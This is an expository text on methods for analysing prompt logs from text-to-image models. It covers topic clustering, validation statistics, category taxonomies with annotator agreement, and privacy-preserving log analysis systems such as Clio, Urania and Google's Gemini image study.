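McCormack and colleagues also compared the most frequent specifiers across the three collections. "Artstation" and "trending on artstation" were in the top ten for both 2022 collections but had dropped out by late 2023, when "white background" came first. They think this is probably because early guides recommended such phrases to get good pictures from Stable Diffusion, and newer versions no longer need them. If so, the change reflects better software at least as much as changing taste, and style topics in general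 partly reflect advice on prompting a particular model.

The percentages for these phrases may be shares of prompts, although McCormack and colleagues call them shares of all specifiers. The ten highest for DiffusionDB add up to 78 percent, which seems unlikely for shares of all specifiers when there are 1.7 million different ones.

Two years are also too few to show a trend. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) notes a lack of large-scale studies that follow prompts over an extended period, so nobody can say with much confidence whether prompts are becoming more alike as more people use image models.

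*Patterns of Creativity* (2024), by Palmini and Cetinic, also follows Sanchez's specifier method. It compares DiffusionDB with Civiverse, a collection of prompts from Civitai. Palmini and Cetinic kept specifiers of fewer than 35 characters that occur at least 300 times, which left about 11,000 from DiffusionDB and 19,000 from Civiverse.

Both limits affect what can become a topic. The length limit sensibly removes whole sentences, but it also removes phrases like "a card for my grandmother's eightieth birthday", which has 46 characters. The frequency limit is stricter for a smaller log. A specifier found in one prompt in 10,000 would pass in a log of 5 million prompts, where it would occur 500 times, but fail in a log of 1.8 million, where it would occur only 180 times. A larger collection can therefore yield more specifiers even if its users' vocabulary is no richer.

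### "Recreational rather than artistic"

McCormack and colleagues conclude that the dominant use of the systems they studied is "recreational rather than artistic". Their main evidence is that most people in the 2023 collection used Midjourney lightly and that coloring books and Christmas were among the topics. They also mention an informal poll that supports this conclusion.

The collection's 34,429 users entered a median of 8 prompts each over 16 days, and three quarters of them entered fewer than 15. Such light use doesn't rule out professional work, since someone who types eight prompts may be a designer who needed one picture for a client. As in the 2022 logs, heavy users wrote most of the prompts. If nearly all of the 936,589 prompts came from people with valid user codes, the most active quarter wrote at least 72 percent of them.

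The topics are weaker evidence. Neither coloring books nor Christmas is among the five largest, and McCormack and colleagues attribute the Christmas topic to collecting the data in late October and early November. A coloring book may be for the user's own children or for sale, but the specifier is the same in both cases, so the clusters cannot show how many people wanted either one. People can also make art for fun. The conclusion is a reasonable guess about Midjourney users in the autumn of 2023, but the clustering adds little support for it.

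A second analysis in the same study shows how much the topics depend on the text being grouped. McCormack and colleagues took 536,014 images that users had chosen to enlarge, had a program write a short caption for each, and ran BERTopic on the captions. The leading topics were illustrations of women and "anime girls", and the word "woman" applied to 22 percent of the images. The prompts had produced topics about resolution and lighting because people type those words, which captions rarely include.

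### Results that move with the settings

Casini and colleagues report that they set HDBSCAN's minimum and maximum cluster sizes, and a third setting that controls how readily clusters merge, "through trial and error", aiming for a meaningful number of clusters. With a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 200, they got 81 topics. Other settings would have produced a different number, so the count partly reflects the analysts' preferences. This is also true of the 40 topics in the Midjourney data.

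Repeated prompts can also create topics. When Casini and colleagues left duplicates in, some clusters contained only copies of one prompt. They also found prompts that an outside service had apparently generated from a template, one of which still contained an unfilled placeholder. These prompts were so alike that they skewed the plot, so the researchers left them out of the published figure. Of 41,108 song prompts, they analyzed the 16,881 that remained after they removed duplicates, very long prompts and prompts in languages other than English. This cleaning makes the topics easier to read, but cluster size then no longer shows how often people made that kind of request.

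The area of a region on a UMAP map doesn't show its share of use, because UMAP may spread a small, varied group over a wide area and pack a large, uniform one into a dot. Contour lines help by showing how densely the points lie, but the DiffusionDB map has one point per distinct prompt, so even the much-repeated prompt naming Lynda Benglis counts once. On McCormack and colleagues' map, each point is a specifier, so "8k" gets one point, and so does a phrase that users typed exactly 100 times. Finding a topic's share of use requires counting submissions or users in the log.

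### Checking whether the groups are real

UMAP makes random choices as it runs, so the same data and settings can give somewhat different clusters under another random seed. The obvious check is to run everything several times and compare the results. Cluster numbers are no help, because cluster 4 in one run may be cluster 17 in the next. The adjusted Rand index compares pairs of texts instead:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

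S is the number of pairs grouped together in both runs. M is the average of the number grouped together in the first run and the number grouped together in the second. E is the number of shared pairs expected by chance, which is the product of the two runs' counts divided by the number of all possible pairs. Identical results score 1, and chance agreement averages 0.

Suppose that a second run moves prompt 3 from the watercolor trio to the photorealistic one. Leaving out prompt 7, there are 15 pairs. The first run puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 7 together, with 4 in common. So E is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, M is 6.5 and the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. This is much lower than the share of pairs that the two runs treat alike, 10 of 15, because a good deal of that agreement would occur by chance.

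If the analyst treats all the texts left out as noise as one big cluster, the index goes up when two runs both put unrelated texts there. It is safer to compare only the texts that both runs clustered and to report how many moved in or out of the noise. McCormack and colleagues do not report how closely a rerun reproduces their 40 topics.

A high index shows only that the grouping is repeatable. The crude method would sort the seven invented prompts by style every time, which would not help an analyst interested in purposes. Finding out whether the groups mean anything to people requires a test with people. Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced the word-intrusion test, in which participants try to pick out the one word that doesn't belong among five leading words from a topic. With "aperture, lens, bokeh, shutter speed, 85mm, Christmas", nearly everyone should pick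 "Christmas". If people do little better than the one in six expected from guessing, the topic probably has no clear theme. Chang and colleagues found that the models that best predicted new text often had topics that were harder for people to interpret.

Word intrusion tests only a cluster's label, which can be clear even when half of the cluster's prompts belong elsewhere. Analysts also need to read a random sample of prompts from each cluster and count how many fit.

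Because such tests take time, many studies rely on automatic coherence scores. Grootendorst used normalized pointwise mutual information, which is high when a topic's leading words occur together more often than chance would suggest. For two words x and y it is

log(p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))) / −log p(x, y)

where p is the share of texts that contain the word or the pair. It runs from −1 to 1. If 5 percent of prompts contain "oil", 20 percent contain "painting" and 4 percent contain both, the score is about 0.43.

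BERTopic's average coherence on a collection of newsgroup posts ranged from 0.149 to 0.173 across four encoders. Grootendorst takes this as a sign of stability, but two sets of topics can have the same coherence and still sort the texts differently. With the encoder that McCormack and colleagues later used, coherence was only 0.066 on Donald Trump's tweets, which are closer to prompts in length. Grootendorst describes such scores as only an indication and cites *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle and colleagues, 2021), which questioned whether they track human judgment for newer topic models. In that paper's experiments, automatic scores showed one model to be the best where human ratings showed no clear best.

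Coherence scores can also mislead because users copy phrases like "highly detailed, sharp focus, trending on artstation" from guides and from each other. A topic made of these words would score very high, since they constantly occur together, but would reveal almost nothing about what anyone wanted. Hoyle and colleagues recommend judging topics by the needs of the people who will use them. Someone looking for fake product photos, for example, could label a hundred such prompts by hand, then check whether the pipeline groups them in one cluster, spreads them across many or leaves them unclustered as noise.

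## Building and checking a set of categories

Clusters can differ from one log to another, and even between runs on the same log. A taxonomy is a fixed set of named and defined categories into which an analyst sorts prompts. Because the categories stay the same, the analyst can compare two logs or two years. A taxonomy can also include a category for something too rare to form a cluster. Examples of taxonomies include the five categories in Google's study of Gemini image requests and the lists of risks that safety teams use in tests.

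Someone has to choose the categories, though, and a use nobody thought of ends up under "other" or in the wrong category. Researchers have chosen categories by spending time with users, by looking through a log and, more recently, by having language models draft them.

### Categories from fieldwork

Jonas Oppenlaender spent three months studying an online community of people who make images from text. In 2022 he described six kinds of prompt modifier, the things people put into a prompt to steer the result:

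- Subject terms name what the picture should show.
- Style modifiers ask for a look, such as "oil painting".
- Image prompts are pictures for the model to use as a guide.
- Quality boosters, such as "award-winning", are there to make any picture better.
- Repeating terms say the same thing more than once to strengthen it.
- Magic terms have little to do with the subject, and people add them in the hope of a surprise.

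Some of these categories depend on why people type a phrase, which may differ from its literal meaning. "8k" literally refers to a resolution, and Resolution was one of the five largest topics McCormack and colleagues found by clustering specifiers. But they also describe a "common folklore" that words like "8k" and "highly detailed" produce better images. The size of the Resolution topic could therefore mean that Midjourney users cared a great deal about resolution, or only that they wanted good pictures.

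Fieldwork is a good way to learn what people mean by a phrase, but it cannot measure how common the phrase is. Its findings also depend on who the researcher meets, and people who discuss prompts online probably know more tricks than someone making a single birthday card.

### Categories from a log

Sanchez's categories came from clusters of DiffusionDB specifiers instead. Turning clusters into categories usually requires a person. Casini and colleagues, for example, had a program name each cluster of song prompts after its three most distinctive words, then inspected the clusters and renamed some.

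The classifier trained on Sanchez's categories has a recall of 72 percent and a precision of 74 percent, so it labels about 97 percent (0.72/0.74) as many fragments as it should. The total is nearly right only because the misses and false alarms almost cancel out. They may not cancel within each category, so the share of lighting terms, for example, could still be quite wrong.

*What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) lists the most frequent kinds of keyword in 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts, including subject, medium, technique, genre, mood, tone, lighting and artistic references. Its examples show that such categories easily overlap. The paper lists "black and white" as a genre and "pastel" as a tone, although both describe color. It lists "poster" as a medium, alongside "photograph", but someone who types "poster" may want a picture that looks like one or may need a poster to advertise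 an event.

Allowing several labels per prompt is a simple way to deal with overlap. For *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a test set for image models, researchers drew 100,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB and had GPT-4 label each one by subject, style and logical relationships. The 13 subject categories include people, animals, vehicles and outdoor scenes, so a man walking a dog in a park can have at least three labels. Category shares then add up to more than 100 percent and can't be read as parts of a whole. The researchers also chose their final prompts to balance the categories, which makes for a good test but means the mix no longer shows what people asked for.

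### Edit requests on Reddit

Editing needs its own categories because the user already has a picture and wants it changed. *REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) collected requests from two Reddit communities where people post a photo and ask others to edit it. r/PhotoshopRequest supplied 261,000 posts, and r/estoration, which specializes in old photos, supplied another 20,000. The finished dataset has about 57,000 examples, with images posted between 2012 and 2021. The requests show what people wanted from human editors before AI tools could do the work, which may differ from what they now ask of a model.

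The taxonomy classifies each edit by its operation, such as adding, removing or enhancing something, and by its subject. Sushko and colleagues adapted the operations from MagicBrush, an earlier editing dataset. The subject categories are based on a sample of 500 images. GPT-4o assigned both labels from the image and the edit request. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's instructions on samples of 100 requests, then used a separate sample to check that the instructions worked beyond the examples used for tuning.

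They ran the same procedure on the test sets of MagicBrush and Emu Edit, whose instructions do not come from real requests:

| Property | REALEDIT compared with the other sets |
|---|---|
| Requests to add something | 36% less than MagicBrush |
| Requests to enhance the picture | 14% more than MagicBrush and Emu Edit |
| Edits to people | 13% more than Emu Edit |
| Edits to man-made objects | 20% less than MagicBrush |
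| Edits to media, such as posters and memes | 15% more than Emu Edit |

People were the main subject of about 55 percent of the 500 sampled photos. Many users wanted a stranger or a shadow removed, or bad lighting fixed. Sushko and colleagues conclude that real users tend to want subtler changes than the artificial datasets contain. The direction of the differences is believable, since people usually photograph what they want in the picture. Their size is harder to interpret because the percentages could be relative differences or percentage points. Media make up only about 10 percent of the test set, so they could not lead by 15 percentage points if both figures count the same thing.

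The cleaning also removed evidence about purpose. In one post, a user said the photo showed them with their mother at their grandmother's wake, and they wanted to frame it for their mother's birthday. GPT-4o's summary, which went into the dataset, was "Restore image damage and enhance clarity". That is enough for an editing model, but an analyst who saw only the summary could not tell that the picture was meant as a gift.

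### Letting language models draft the categories

A language model can read a sample of texts, suggest categories and then sort the whole collection. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) divide this work among several copies of a model with different instructions. The user supplies the texts, a range for the number of categories and, optionally, a sentence about what the categories are for, such as "cluster by issue type".

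Six or seven "proposers" each read a random sample and draft a set of categories. Their approaches differ. For example, one splits categories finely, while another merges them when in doubt. A "synthesizer" combines the drafts, checking some of the underlying texts to see whether similar names refer to the same thing. An "auditor" then tries to place previously unread texts in the categories and rates each placement from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit).

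When a category looks weak, an "investigator" searches the collection and recommends a change, such as splitting the category or rewriting its definition. A "critic" looks for overlaps, gaps and unclear boundaries. A coordinating model chooses which step to run next. The process stops when the critic finds no serious problems, the auditor can place more than 85 percent of texts and every category averages at least 4. It also stops if the last two or three steps have brought no improvement. A cheaper model then sorts every text using only the written definitions.

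A category can get the wrong definition when a text is misread, as happened with complaints from one bank's customers. One proposer's sample included a complaint about receiving the wrong amount of "cash back". The synthesizer took this to be about loyalty rewards and created a category for them. The auditor could place similar texts in that category only with low confidence. The investigator found at least 15 complaints about cash machines and none about rewards, so it recommended a new definition.

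The method is meant to produce a general rule for texts near the boundary between two categories. In a set of requests to a voice assistant, the investigator considered merging questions about traffic with requests for directions. It kept them separate and recommended mutually exclusive definitions, with one covering how to get somewhere and the other covering road conditions. In the final sorting, 14 of the 15 traffic questions went to the right category.

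Löwe and Silcock compared the results with existing labels on seven collections of English text, none of which contained image prompts. The table gives averages over three runs, in which the method was given the approximate number of categories to find. Accuracy is the share of texts placed in the right category after each category the method found is paired with the existing one it matches best.

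| Texts | Existing categories | Adjusted Rand index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a bank | 77 | 0.71 | 81% |
| Voice-assistant requests, by domain | 18 | 0.65 | 75% |
| The same requests, by intent | 60 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Virtual-assistant queries, some outside every category | 150 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 0.57 | 74% |
| Titles of forum questions | 121 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Reddit comments, by emotion | 27 | 0.09 | 33% |

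The method's adjusted Rand index was on average 47 percent higher than the best earlier method's. Most of the improvement came from the drafting, since skipping the auditor, investigator and critic lowered the index by only 0.01. The hint about the number of categories can matter much more, but an analyst with a new prompt log has no correct number to supply. Without the hint, one run on the forum titles found 35 categories instead of 121, and its index was 0.18, compared with 0.46 in a run with the hint.

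Runs differed most on texts that fit no category. The virtual-assistant set has 1,000 queries outside all 150 categories. One run correctly left 891 of them uncategorized, while another created new categories, such as trivia and household advice, and left only 289 uncategorized. Both treatments are reasonable, but they would produce "other" categories of very different sizes.

The method can also miss rare categories. It merged three forums about blockchain programming because it found few recognizable titles from two of them, which had only 19 and 15 of the 4,156 titles. It could merge a rare kind of misuse into a larger, harmless category in the same way, so an analyst who cares about a particular misuse should define its category in advance.

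### Subject, style and purpose

The two rows for voice-assistant requests contain the same 2,974 texts, sorted once by domain and once by intent. Image prompts can likewise be sorted by what the picture shows, what it looks like or what the user wants it for. Five invented prompts give a different "top use" each time:

| Prompt | Subject | Style | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox with balloons, watercolor, birthday card for my niece | Animal | Watercolor | Greeting card |
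| fox head, flat vector, logo for a football club | Animal | Flat vector | Logo |
| fox asleep in the snow, photorealistic | Animal | Photorealistic | Cannot tell |
| lighthouse, photorealistic, poster for our summer sale | Building | Photorealistic | Advertising |
| old couple dancing, photorealistic, anniversary card | People | Photorealistic | Greeting card |

The most common subject is animals, at 60 percent, the most common style is photorealism, also at 60 percent, and the most common purpose is greeting cards, at 40 percent. A headline could truthfully call any of these the top use of image models, though only greeting cards are a use in the everyday sense.

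The available taxonomies mostly cover subject and style, probably because prompts contain few words about the user's intent. Labeling by purpose is likely to be harder for any method, because the purpose is often missing from the text. Löwe and Silcock found the same problem in their tests. The existing labels put "i need a cup of coffee" under smart-home devices because a coffee machine would handle the request, but nothing in the wording indicates that.

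### Definitions and double labeling

A category needs a written definition that someone who has never seen the log can apply. Löwe and Silcock have their models define the concept and state its boundaries as general rules, instead of summarizing the examples found so far. A definition of "advertising" might require the prompt to mention a business, a product or a sale. The lighthouse poster would then qualify, but a prompt that mentions only a poster would not.

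"Cannot tell" should be separate from "other". The sleeping fox has no stated purpose, whereas a picture for a court exhibit has one that the list may lack. Many prompts under "other" suggest that the taxonomy needs new categories, but new categories would not help with prompts under "cannot tell". The analyst should also report the size of "cannot tell", because leaving those prompts out raises the other shares without any new evidence. Dropping the sleeping fox from the five prompts, for example, raises the share for greeting cards from 40 to 50 percent.

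To test the definitions, two people label the same random sample without consulting each other. A confusion table then shows how often each pair of labels occurred. Here is an invented one for 100 prompts:

| | Second person: personal | Second person: commercial | Second person: cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: personal | 30 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| First person: commercial | 2 | 18 | 5 | 25 |
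| First person: cannot tell | 3 | 2 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 18 + 25 = 73 prompts, but some of that would happen even if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.34, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

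The table is more useful than the single number for improving the definitions. The largest disagreement is over the 10 prompts that the first person called personal and the second could not classify. Perhaps the first person assumed that any picture of a pet was personal. A rule that "personal" requires a named recipient or occasion might settle most of those cases. Until then, the share of personal use is 45 percent according to one person and 35 percent according to the other.

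Kappa is especially helpful with rare categories. Suppose two people each find 20 logo requests among 1,000 prompts, but only 10 of those prompts are the same. They agree on 98 percent of the prompts, mostly because nearly all of them are obviously not logo requests. They would agree on about 96.1 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.49.

A kappa score measures agreement only on the labels that people compared. Sushko and colleagues report 0.61, which they call substantial agreement, but that score comes from two people judging whether examples were good enough for the test set. It doesn't measure how well GPT-4o assigned operations and subjects.

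### When two models agree

Using a second language model instead of a second person is much cheaper. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 960 posts from four photo-editing communities and had two models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5.3, label whether each request named a tool. It counted only requests on which the models agreed. The models agreed on 94 percent of requests in r/PhotoshopRequest, and 99 percent of the 211 counted requests there named no tool. In r/editmyraw, they agreed on 77 percent, and none of the 38 counted requests named a tool.

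Leaving out the posts on which the models disagreed removes the hard cases, which could affect the results. Each community supplied 240 posts. If the agreement rates apply to posts, with one request per post, the models disagreed on about 14 posts in r/PhotoshopRequest and 55 in r/editmyraw. If every disputed post were a request that named a tool, the share naming no tool would be 93 percent in r/PhotoshopRequest and 41 percent in r/editmyraw. The true figure for r/editmyraw is probably much higher, since some of the disputed posts may not have been requests, but the agreed labels alone don't establish that it is 100 percent.

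Two models can also agree on a wrong label, because they may have learned from much the same text and may misread a phrase in the same way. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, which involved judging pictures instead of sorting requests, the same two models often made the same mistake. The researchers showed them edits that were one and a half times too strong, together with the correct result, and asked whether the edits were acceptable. Of 33 such edits, GLM-5.3 wrongly accepted about 31 and Qwen3.5 about 27, so both must have been wrong on at least 25, or about three quarters. People judged 73 percent of these edits correctly.

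People can also share mistakes, and existing human labels contain some. Löwe and Silcock found a request for today's weather forecast labeled as fitting no category, even though the set has one for weather. But people who have studied the definitions can discuss a disputed prompt, explain their reasons and correct the rule. It makes sense to have at least two trained people label a random sample, settle their disagreements and compare the model with the settled labels. If the people reached a kappa of only 0.59 before their discussion, two models that agree at 0.9 may just be applying the same unstated assumption.

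## Studying a company's own logs without reading them

Provider logs are the best record of how people use image models because they can cover every request that reaches the company's service, including those that users would never make in a public channel. They are also the hardest to study, because companies are reluctant to let anyone read their users' requests, and reading a prompt is the most reliable way to check how a program labeled it.

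*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists obstacles to reading conversation logs, which include privacy and competition, as they did for search logs. Reading conversations can also distress reviewers, and millions of messages a day are too many for any team to read. Images make the privacy problem worse because people upload photos of themselves and their families. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say they could not have carried out Google's study of Gemini image requests if it had required looking at the images.

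### Clio: summaries and minimum group sizes

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its chatbot Claude. A language model summarizes each conversation, and Clio groups the embeddings of the summaries with k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until little changes. Unlike HDBSCAN, it puts every summary in a group. A language model then titles and describes each group from a sample of its summaries.

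To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models that write its summaries and group descriptions to leave out private details. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes groups that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio recovered the categories with 94 percent accuracy.

These protections can fail because they depend on language models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found that an outsider could sometimes get past all the layers of protection and learn private details.

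The minimum group size also hides rare uses. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. The company can therefore learn more about misuse than it publishes, although even then Clio is used to find patterns across many conversations.

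In spring 2026, three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic (2026) reports that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories for conversations with Claude.

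Anthropic told the researchers about most of the misuse that turned up, but altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5 percent of categories and conversations in each study.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a language model follows instructions. A procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E,

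Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the whole process that turns the raw data into the published results, including some random noise. A record is one conversation. The inequality has to hold in both directions, so adding a conversation can't raise or lower the probability of any result by much. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much the probability can change, and smaller values are stricter. The number δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails.

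Google's image study has ε ≤ 0.04 and δ = 0. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.04. A result with a 10 percent chance of appearing without that conversation would have a 9.6 to 10.4 percent chance with it. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that the conversation was in the data could be at most 51 percent sure after reading the study. With ε = 1, that person could become 73 percent sure, and with ε = 5, more than 99 percent sure.

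A program publishes a count under this guarantee by adding a random whole number to it, with large numbers much less likely than small ones. With ε = 1, the added number is between −3 and 3 about 97 percent of the time. Adding it barely affects a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 1 hard to tell from 0.

Two further rules make longer analyses possible. Budgets add up, so two steps with ε = 1 each use at most 2 in total. Once a result satisfies the guarantee, anyone can process it further without weakening the protection, as long as they don't go back to the raw data.

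Genmoji are custom emoji that people describe in words. Apple uses differential privacy to study the prompts of users who have agreed to share analytics data. It promises a mathematical guarantee that "unique or rare prompts aren't discovered", so the method misses rare requests by design.

### Urania step by step

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google later used for its image study. The system resembles Clio but adds noise at each step where information about a conversation could otherwise reach the published results.

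Urania first uses a language model to summarize each conversation and an encoder to turn the summary into an embedding. A private version of k-means then finds group centers, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest center but never publishes these assignments.

Next, the program counts the conversations in each group, adds noise to the counts and skips any group whose noisy count is below a minimum. It draws a sample from each remaining group, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Analysts can build that list from public conversations or from the private ones. If they use the private ones, the program drops words with low noisy counts before a model shortens the list.

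Suppose one group contains requests for bakery logos. In the sample, "logo" applies to 170 conversations, "bakery" to 150, "pastel" to 60 and "wedding" to 4. One conversation can affect five keyword counts, so each needs about five times as much noise as a single count would. With ε = 1 for this step, the noise is usually no more than 15 either way. "Logo" and "bakery" stay at the top, but a reader can't tell from the noisy count for "wedding" whether the true number was 4, 3 or 0.

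Finally, a language model writes a description of the group from the most frequent keywords alone. The model isn't given the conversations at this stage, so it cannot repeat a name or address from one of them. It may still combine the keywords wrongly. Given "logo", "bakery" and "pastel", it might describe pastel logos when some users wanted a pastel shop front.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio it also found:

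| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Between the first two private settings, it fell by only 11 percent while topic coverage fell by 36 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering may systematically leave out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not determine which ones from their tests.

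Language models that compared the two systems' summaries rated Urania's better 62 to 70 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, because both systems averaged below 1.4 on a five-point scale when a model scored their summaries separately.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, also describe an attack that tries to determine whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The difference is small, and a better attack might score higher against either system. The proof is a stronger reason to trust Urania because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

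Including the budgets for group sizes and the keyword list, the settings in the table have a total ε of between 5 and 17. The image study's limit of 0.04 is over a hundred times smaller than the strictest of these, yet it produced hundreds of groups. Part of the explanation is probably random sampling. Most conversations never enter the analysis, and outsiders don't know which ones do. If each conversation has a probability q of being in the sample, the total becomes

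ε_total = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 5 and a sample of one conversation in 4,000, the total is about 0.036. Tucker-Ray and colleagues confirm that they sampled this way but don't give the rate or explain how they divided the budget between steps.

### CALLIOPE and SHIP

Two newer systems from Google researchers address different weaknesses in Urania. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) does not use embeddings or private clustering, the step where Urania loses the most detail. Instead, a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The program counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and drops the rare keywords. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and assigns each summary to one topic. The process repeats within each topic to find subtopics.

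With a small privacy budget, CALLIOPE keeps fewer keywords and its topics become broader, while Urania's groups become nearly random. CALLIOPE's descriptions matched the conversations in each group better than Urania's did, even though Urania had twice the total privacy budget. The two did about equally well in a test of whether a model could spot a conversation from another group. CALLIOPE costs more to run, about $175 compared with $40 for a collection of over a million short texts.

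If no keywords survive, CALLIOPE's model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list may look sensible even though it isn't based on the logs, so analysts need to check the noisy size of each topic before they treat it as a finding.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. Its system uses a model to identify the attributes those questions involve, such as purpose and style. For each attribute, the system finds categories in the data, discards those whose noisy counts are low and uses a model to suggest others that may be missing. It then classifies every conversation and publishes a synthetic table, made of invented rows whose totals and combinations resemble the real ones.

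An analyst could use the table to estimate how many logo requests asked for watercolor, because it keeps several attributes together. Urania's group descriptions don't allow that estimate. On factual questions about WildChat with ε = 1, 63.0 percent of the answers based on SHIP's output were correct, compared with 45.3 percent for the next best system and 6.0 percent for Urania. The test suits SHIP, since Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. Chen and colleagues also note that they built the reference answers with three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may have helped it.

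SHIP's suggested categories could help with rare uses, because a category can exist even when too few people asked for it to meet the minimum. The system still did badly with long sequences of topics within a conversation, because there are so many possible sequences that each one is rare.

### Google's study of Nano Banana requests

Google introduced Nano Banana, its image models in Gemini, in late 2025. By May 2026, people had made more than 50 billion images with them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues took a random worldwide sample of conversations that used the models during 90 days in the first quarter of 2026. The first filters left 2.1 million conversations with over 5.2 million prompts, or about 2.5 prompts each.

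The researchers used Urania to generate a set of purposes, then settled on five categories. They replaced the broad category of recreation and personal expression with a narrower one for social and viral images. Urania identified 831 clusters within the five categories. A model also marked whether each conversation had each of 21 features, such as a request to change the lighting. The study defines only 20 of these features, and its results include some that it doesn't define, such as changes to clothing. Each feature counts once per conversation, even if several prompts mention it.

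| Category | Clusters | Most common features | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and viral | 375 | People, several subjects, exact positions, lighting | Starting again was about twice as common as asking for a small change |
| Brand and marketing | 191 | Exact positions, people, lighting, things to leave out | Most likely to ask for specific text in the image |
| Products and e-commerce | 135 | People, exact positions, clothing, lighting | Nearly nine in ten gave no sign of the user's work role |
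| Architecture and space | 66 | Exact positions, lighting, several subjects | Most likely to suggest professional work |
| Education and technical information | 64 | People, exact positions, several subjects | About a third asked for text |

Nearly 80 percent of the social and viral conversations involved people. The cluster titles include birthday cards, sports jerseys, aging a face and turning photos into cartoons. Meme formats and absurd humor were the rarest features, even in this category. This may understate how often people were trying to be funny, because a prompt can be part of a joke without mentioning it.

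People were the most common feature in product images, perhaps because sellers wanted to show clothes and jewelry on models. People were also the most common feature in educational images, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues think this could be due to anatomy pictures and repair guides that show hands. Most of the users who requested scientific illustrations, and whose role the model could identify, were students or individual researchers.

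In several kinds of marketing work, most requests were for brands that were original or fictional, or that Gemini did not recognize. Tucker-Ray and colleagues suggest that some of these users were starting new ventures. That is possible, but Gemini may also fail to recognize a bakery that has been open for twenty years.

The analysts also counted mentions of the 200 artists most searched for on Google. Rembrandt came first, followed by Salvador Dalí and Francisco Goya. The study gives only the order, so Rembrandt's lead could have been small or large. The order of sports depends on how the analysts divided them. Motorsports came first, "football (ambiguous)" second, soccer fourth and American football nineteenth, so a single football category might have come first.

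### Differences between countries

For eight features, Tucker-Ray and colleagues list the ten countries with the highest shares. The top three were:

| Feature | Countries with the highest shares of conversations |
|---|---|
| People | India 65.5%, Iraq 65.3%, Somalia 65.0% |
| Changes to clothing | Bangladesh 35.2%, Morocco 29.3%, Egypt 28.4% |
| Exact positions | Malaysia 32.2%, Singapore 30.1%, Estonia 29.1% |
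| Lighting | Somalia 28.4%, Malaysia 28.3%, India 28.1% |
| Starting again | Cambodia 21.2%, Hong Kong 18.9%, Singapore 18.0% |
| Imitating an artist, person or character | Chile 5.2%, Argentina 5.0%, United States 4.9% |
| Absurdity or humor | Argentina 2.6%, Japan 2.5%, Poland 2.5% |
| Meme format | Pakistan 0.7%, United States 0.7%, Philippines 0.6% |

The figure for clothing covers any change of clothes, such as into a football shirt or a suit for a job application. It does not show how many requests were sexual or involved someone who had not agreed to the edit.

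Many of the countries' shares are also too close to rank reliably. A country qualified if more than 100 of its conversations had the feature. If Estonia only just qualified for exact positions, its 29.1 percent came from about 350 conversations, with a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way, while the whole top ten runs from 32.2 to 28.1 percent. The rule also favors small countries with high shares, because a country with 350 conversations in the sample can qualify only if its share is about 29 percent or more.

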